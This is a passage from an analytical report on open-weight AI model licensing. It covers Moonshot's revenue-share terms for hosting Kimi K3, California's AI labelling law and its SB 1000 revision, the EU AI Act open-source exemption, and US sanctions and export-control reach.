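Suppose a hosting company earns $10 million a month from K3 and spends $6 million of that on computers and staff. These figures are invented, and real margins could be very different. The company would pass Moonshot's $20 million threshold in its third month even if it sold nothing else. It could then sign an agreement, continue without one, or stop offering K3. If it stopped, assume that customers who account for $6 million of the monthly sales would switch to another open-weight model on the same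 service, and that costs would fall in proportion to sales.

| Choice | Monthly sales | Costs | Paid to Moonshot | Left for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without an agreement | $10 million | $6 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| Sign at 10% | $10 million | $6 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Sign at 30% | $10 million | $6 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Replace K3 with a free model | $6 million | $3.6 million | Nothing | $2.4 million |

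At 30%, Moonshot would take three quarters of the host's profit. To recover it, the host would have to raise prices by 43%, bringing in about $14.3 million for the same work. It would then be charging about $21.40 for output that Moonshot sells for $15, and many customers would probably leave.

The threat of a lawsuit does not justify such a large payment. A year's share at 30% comes to $36 million. If the host expected to spend $5 million defending itself, and to pay the $36 million only if it lost, refusing would be cheaper unless its chance of losing was above 86%. This calculation leaves out the risk that a court would order the host to stop selling K3 or award more than the unpaid share. Even so, a company that doubts copyright covers weights would probably put its chance of losing much lower than 86%.

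Early access to a model can be worth paying for. If a host without Moonshot's help started a month late with a model that sells well for six months, it would lose a sixth of its sales. With costs at 60% of revenue, the host would earn more by paying up to about 7% of revenue than by starting late. A longer delay, or the loss of the next model as well, would justify a larger share.

On these assumptions, a host might sensibly sign at 5% or 10%, but would need much stronger reasons to accept 30%. Neither Moonshot nor its partners have published the percentages they agreed on, so the smaller platforms may pay far less than Moonshot asked of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A host that signs gives up its best legal argument, because its promise to pay does not depend on whether copyright protects the weights.

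Moonshot could still earn a lot from a modest share. According to the Tencent article, if other companies sold $1 billion of Kimi services a year, an average share of 20% would bring Moonshot $200 million, and it would not have to pay for the computers. Sacra puts Moonshot's annualised revenue at about $1 billion in August 2026.

### Competition from models with no fee

The host's option of switching to a free model, shown in the last row of the table, limits what Moonshot can charge. A host that can earn $2.4 million a month by replacing K3 with a free model will not sign an agreement that leaves it with less. After $6 million in costs, it can pay Moonshot at most $1.6 million, or 16% of its sales, and still earn that much. The closer the free model comes to K3 in quality, the more customers will accept it and the lower the limit becomes.

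Several capable models carry no such fee. DeepSeek released V4 Pro under the MIT licence, and the Tencent article lists Tencent's Hy4 preview and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash under Apache 2.0. A cloud company can build a business of any size on these models without paying their developers. According to the article, 30% is therefore the most a developer can ask while its model is ahead, and is unlikely to become a standard charge.

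Alibaba is also seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new Qwen model, according to Reuters, and MiniMax requires commercial users above a certain revenue to get written permission. If enough leading developers set similar conditions, large hosts will have fewer free alternatives and Moonshot will be able to charge more.

Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires large companies that sell access to models to pass a Z.AI security review, rather than make a payment, before using the model commercially. The requirement applies only if the company's group has revenue above $10 billion over 12 months. That is 500 times Moonshot's threshold and would affect mainly the largest cloud companies. Such a company might find a review cheaper than giving up a share of its revenue, although it would have to let a supplier assess its security.

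A lead over free models may not last long. According to Sacra, newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI had overtaken K3's July benchmark results by late November, and Moonshot's demand for a share of revenue could make competing models more attractive. Moonshot responded with K3.1 Pro, but may not be able to keep releasing models so quickly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. A host would then have less reason to give up revenue now for early access to the next model.

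## How do governments use or override the developer's terms?

A hosting agreement for Kimi K3 can bring Moonshot money, but it also creates a deal that the US government could block. California requires developers to respond when licensees disable AI labels, and the European Union exempts developers from some duties if their licences are open enough. Government lawyers can also sue people who misuse a model, whatever its licence allows.

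### California's short-lived duty to revoke

The California AI Transparency Act requires developers to put a hidden label, called a latent disclosure, in the images, video and audio that their AI systems generate. The label identifies the developer, the system and the time of creation, so that people can check where the content came from. The Act does not require labels on text.

Once someone else runs the system, the developer depends on them to keep the labels, so the original Act used the licence to enforce labelling. Its text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), gave developers 96 hours to revoke the licence of anyone they caught disabling the labels.

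Henderson and Lemley examined this version, which was in force for only about eight weeks. GovBuddy's *AB 853* (2025) shows that an amendment had moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's guide published that month, still listed the 96-hour rule. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which took effect immediately and replaced the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The table compares the two versions, using the text of SB 1000 published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026).

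| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose system has over a million monthly users | Any whose system is publicly accessible in California |
| When granting a licence | Require the licensee by contract to keep the labels | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| On learning that a licensee has disabled the labels | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, terminate permission or send a notice |
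| The licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report back |
| If the licensee does not comply | Public lawyers may seek an injunction | The developer must report the licensee to the Attorney General |

SB 1000 also ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the new version allows, so the 96-hour deadline probably never cost a developer anything.

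GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators, had argued that the revocation rule conflicted with open-source licences, which are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable. Apache 2.0, for example, calls its copyright grant irrevocable. In *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, Kühn (2026) replied that GitHub had misunderstood free software licences and that the AI systems in question were not free software anyway. The second point doesn't resolve the conflict, because Apache 2.0 calls its grant irrevocable whether or not the model it covers counts as free software.

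The final law largely avoids the conflict. An August draft, discussed in The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, still required developers to terminate a licensee's permission. The final version lets them send a notice instead.

### What termination does to a downloaded copy

Suppose a developer publishes an image generator under Apache 2.0. A studio in Los Angeles downloads it, deletes the code that labels its pictures, and sells the pictures. If the developer terminates the studio's licence, the studio's copy will still work.

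The developer has to act only if it knows what the studio did and can identify the studio. The Act does not require it to monitor or investigate anyone. If the developer sends a notice, the studio must restore the labels or stop using the model, including any copies and altered versions. This duty comes from the Act, so it does not depend on a contract or on copyright in the weights.

If the developer terminates the studio's permission without sending a notice, it is less clear whether the studio must stop. The Act imposes the duty to stop on a licensee that "receives a notice", and its termination option doesn't mention a notice. The developer would have met its own duty under the Act, but the studio might have to stop only if the licence itself could compel it to. A notice is therefore probably a stronger measure than termination.

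If a studio ignores the notice, public lawyers can sue it for $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a new violation for a developer, but not for a licensee unless it publishes a system of its own and so becomes a developer. A profitable studio might therefore pay the penalty rather than comply. SB 1000 also removed the clause that let public lawyers seek an injunction against a licensee, although California's law against unfair business practices might still allow one.

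The Build goes slightly too far in concluding that a developer with a permissive licence has no licensees in the relevant sense and almost nothing to do, since Apache 2.0 grants a licence to every recipient and a studio that advertised unlabelled pictures would be easy to identify. But most people who remove labels have no reason to announce it.

The Act also requires labels to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as this is technically feasible. No developer can guarantee such labels once others hold the weights, and The Build warns that courts might read the requirement as a ban on publishing open-weight models in California, despite the feasibility limit. This seems unlikely, because the Act has separate rules for websites that offer weights for download, and the legislature would have had little reason to regulate those sites if it thought it was banning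 what they offer.

From 1 January 2027, those websites may not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the labels. SB 1000 made this rule much broader by removing the million-user threshold, so a site such as Hugging Face must also consider image generators uploaded by hobbyists. The Build expects sites to respond with automatic filters, regional blocks or a requirement that uploaders vouch for their models. The rule could do more than termination to keep unlabelled generators away from newcomers, who mostly look for models on a few large sites, but it will not affect people who already have one.

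The US government has considered relying even more heavily on licences. Henderson and Lemley quote a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested that officials could review and approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. Such a review might make the terms clearer, but they would not bind someone who gets a copy without the licence.

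### Which licences count as open in the European Union?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model's licence terms affect the developer's legal duties. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act excuses developers from these duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, though they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

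The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify for the open-source exemptions in the EU's AI Act. People must be free to use, change and share the model without paying. A licence fails if it permits only research or non-commercial use, restricts users above a certain size, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The developer may still require credit and set narrow, proportionate bans on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights.

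Llama 4 fails this test because of its 700-million-user cap, even though the cap excludes only a few companies. Mistral's revenue limit and Moonshot's hosting clause for K3 should fail too. Apache 2.0 and MIT pass. Bans on harmful uses are harder to judge. A ban on malware looks like a safety rule, but the ban on sexually explicit material in Google's earlier Gemma terms probably goes further than the Commission allows. The Commission is still more tolerant than the Open Source Initiative, which rejects any ban on a field of use.

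The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", so it is of little use to developers of the largest models. The AI Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per active weight for each token of training text. With 104 billion active weights, K3 would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and Alibaba had already trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. The exemption may therefore encourage developers of smaller models to choose permissive licences, but it probably gives Moonshot no reason to drop its hosting clause.

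### Laws that bind users directly

In 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney filed a complaint against Sol Ecom and other owners of deepfake websites. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, cites the complaint's figure of more than 200 million visits to such sites in the first six months of 2024. Not every visit produces an image, but the number shows that the sites were not hidden. A website has to attract customers, so government lawyers can find it much more easily than a person who runs the same model at home.

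The developers of the underlying models could also have tried to sue. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 2, for example, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Henderson and Lemley call such cases perfect tests of a licence. No developer has brought one, and they think the legal doubts are a better explanation than cost, since some developers are among the world's largest companies and lawyers might take the worst cases for free.

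Prosecutors can also charge individuals. Henderson and Lemley cite an Associated Press report on criminal cases against people accused of using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Police can find such images on someone's computer or in their messages without knowing which model produced them or what its licence allowed.

California added to these laws on the day it replaced the revocation rule. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks, which can identify AI-generated content. It also lists stronger civil and criminal laws against impersonation, and measures against people who make explicit deepfakes of Californians without their consent. These laws can apply to someone who got an image generator from a stranger and never saw its licence.

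These laws fit Henderson and Lemley's preference for statutes over "private fiat". A licence adds little when it forbids conduct that is already illegal, such as fraud, because public authorities have investigative powers that a developer lacks. It adds more when it forbids something lawful, but a statute could often forbid the same thing.

Meta's licence for Llama bans using the model to help run an electricity grid. If legislators thought this use was dangerous, they could tell the grid's regulator to restrict it. The rule would apply equally whether a company accepted the licence, downloaded an unlicensed copy or rented the model. The regulator could also inspect the control room, which Meta cannot do.

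Direct laws have their own limits. A California court may struggle to enforce an order against a website owner in another country. The First Amendment rules out some bans. A statute is no easier to enforce than a licence if police never learn about an image that someone makes and keeps at home.

A public authority can also treat a breach of a company's terms as evidence of unfair conduct. Henderson and Lemley report that Federal Trade Commissioner Holyoak said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. This was one commissioner's opinion, not a ruling. If the agency adopted it, the government would be enforcing a ban on competition that OpenAI might be unable to enforce itself. Henderson and Lemley consider such bans bad public policy.

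### Why a contract is easier to block than a download

American companies could download most earlier Kimi models and sell access to them without contacting Moonshot. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks courts might not let the government prohibit this. A download could count as a transfer of "information", which is exempt from some US controls, rather than as a service or other transaction.

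The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, contains an exemption of this sort. It prevents the president from using the Act to regulate imports of "information or informational materials", such as books and films. In *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), a federal judge relied partly on this exemption to block a ban on new downloads of the TikTok app. Model weights are a harder case than films or videos because people use them to do work as well as to learn or communicate, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

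The argument is much weaker for a host that signs an agreement with Moonshot and pays it a share of revenue. Interconnected points to the Commerce Department's ICTS rule, which lets officials block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries on national security grounds. The government has seldom used the rule, but Moonshot's lawyers would find it hard to argue that it doesn't apply, because a hosting agreement is plainly a transaction. Signing contracts with American companies also exposes Moonshot more to American courts.

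If US officials carry out their threat to blacklist Moonshot, the effect will depend on which list they use. The Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company. A host could still pay Moonshot, but might need government permission to send it American software or technical information. The Treasury Department's main sanctions list forbids nearly all dealings with a company, including payments. Interconnected is referring to the Treasury type of listing when it describes a hosting contract as a clear case of doing business with a listed company.

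| Use of Kimi K3 by an American company | Dealings with Moonshot | Exposure to US restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| A bank downloads it for internal analysis | None beyond the public licence | Uncertain, because the download may be exempt information |
| A small host runs it without an agreement | None beyond the public licence | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| A large host signs and shares revenue | Contract and payments | High |
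| A customer rents it from that host | Indirect | Could lose the service if the host must stop |

The public licence may itself look like a dealing with Moonshot, because it grants permission in return for promises. But if copyright does not cover weights, the bank needs no permission and could argue that it only received a file. The doubt about copyright that makes Moonshot's licence hard to enforce might therefore also help an American user resist a ban.

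Blocking the contract would not remove K3 from anyone's machines. A large host that could no longer pay Moonshot would have to stop selling the model or continue without the separate agreement the licence requires. If the government had banned only dealings with Moonshot, the host might continue, particularly if it doubted that Moonshot could win a lawsuit. The sanctions would then deprive Moonshot of revenue while Americans kept using its model. To stop that use, the government would need a wider ban, and the exemption for information could again become an obstacle.

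### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". One chokepoint is a model that runs on its developer's own servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

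A similar order about Llama 4 would have had much less effect. Meta could have stopped helping foreign companies, but those companies would have kept their copies of the model. The order might have applied to American hosts serving foreign customers, if the government could treat access to a hosted model as an export. But those customers could have used a host in another country or run the model themselves.

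A government has more power over a model before the developer publishes the weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and in May the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Such a rule can keep a model from spreading only if it applies before publication and the government can regulate the developer. An American rule could delay a release by Meta but not one by Moonshot, which publishes from China.

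Chip controls can affect Chinese developers as well, and could slow Moonshot's releases. They also limit who can run a model as large as K3 after its release, but are much less effective against small models that run on a laptop.
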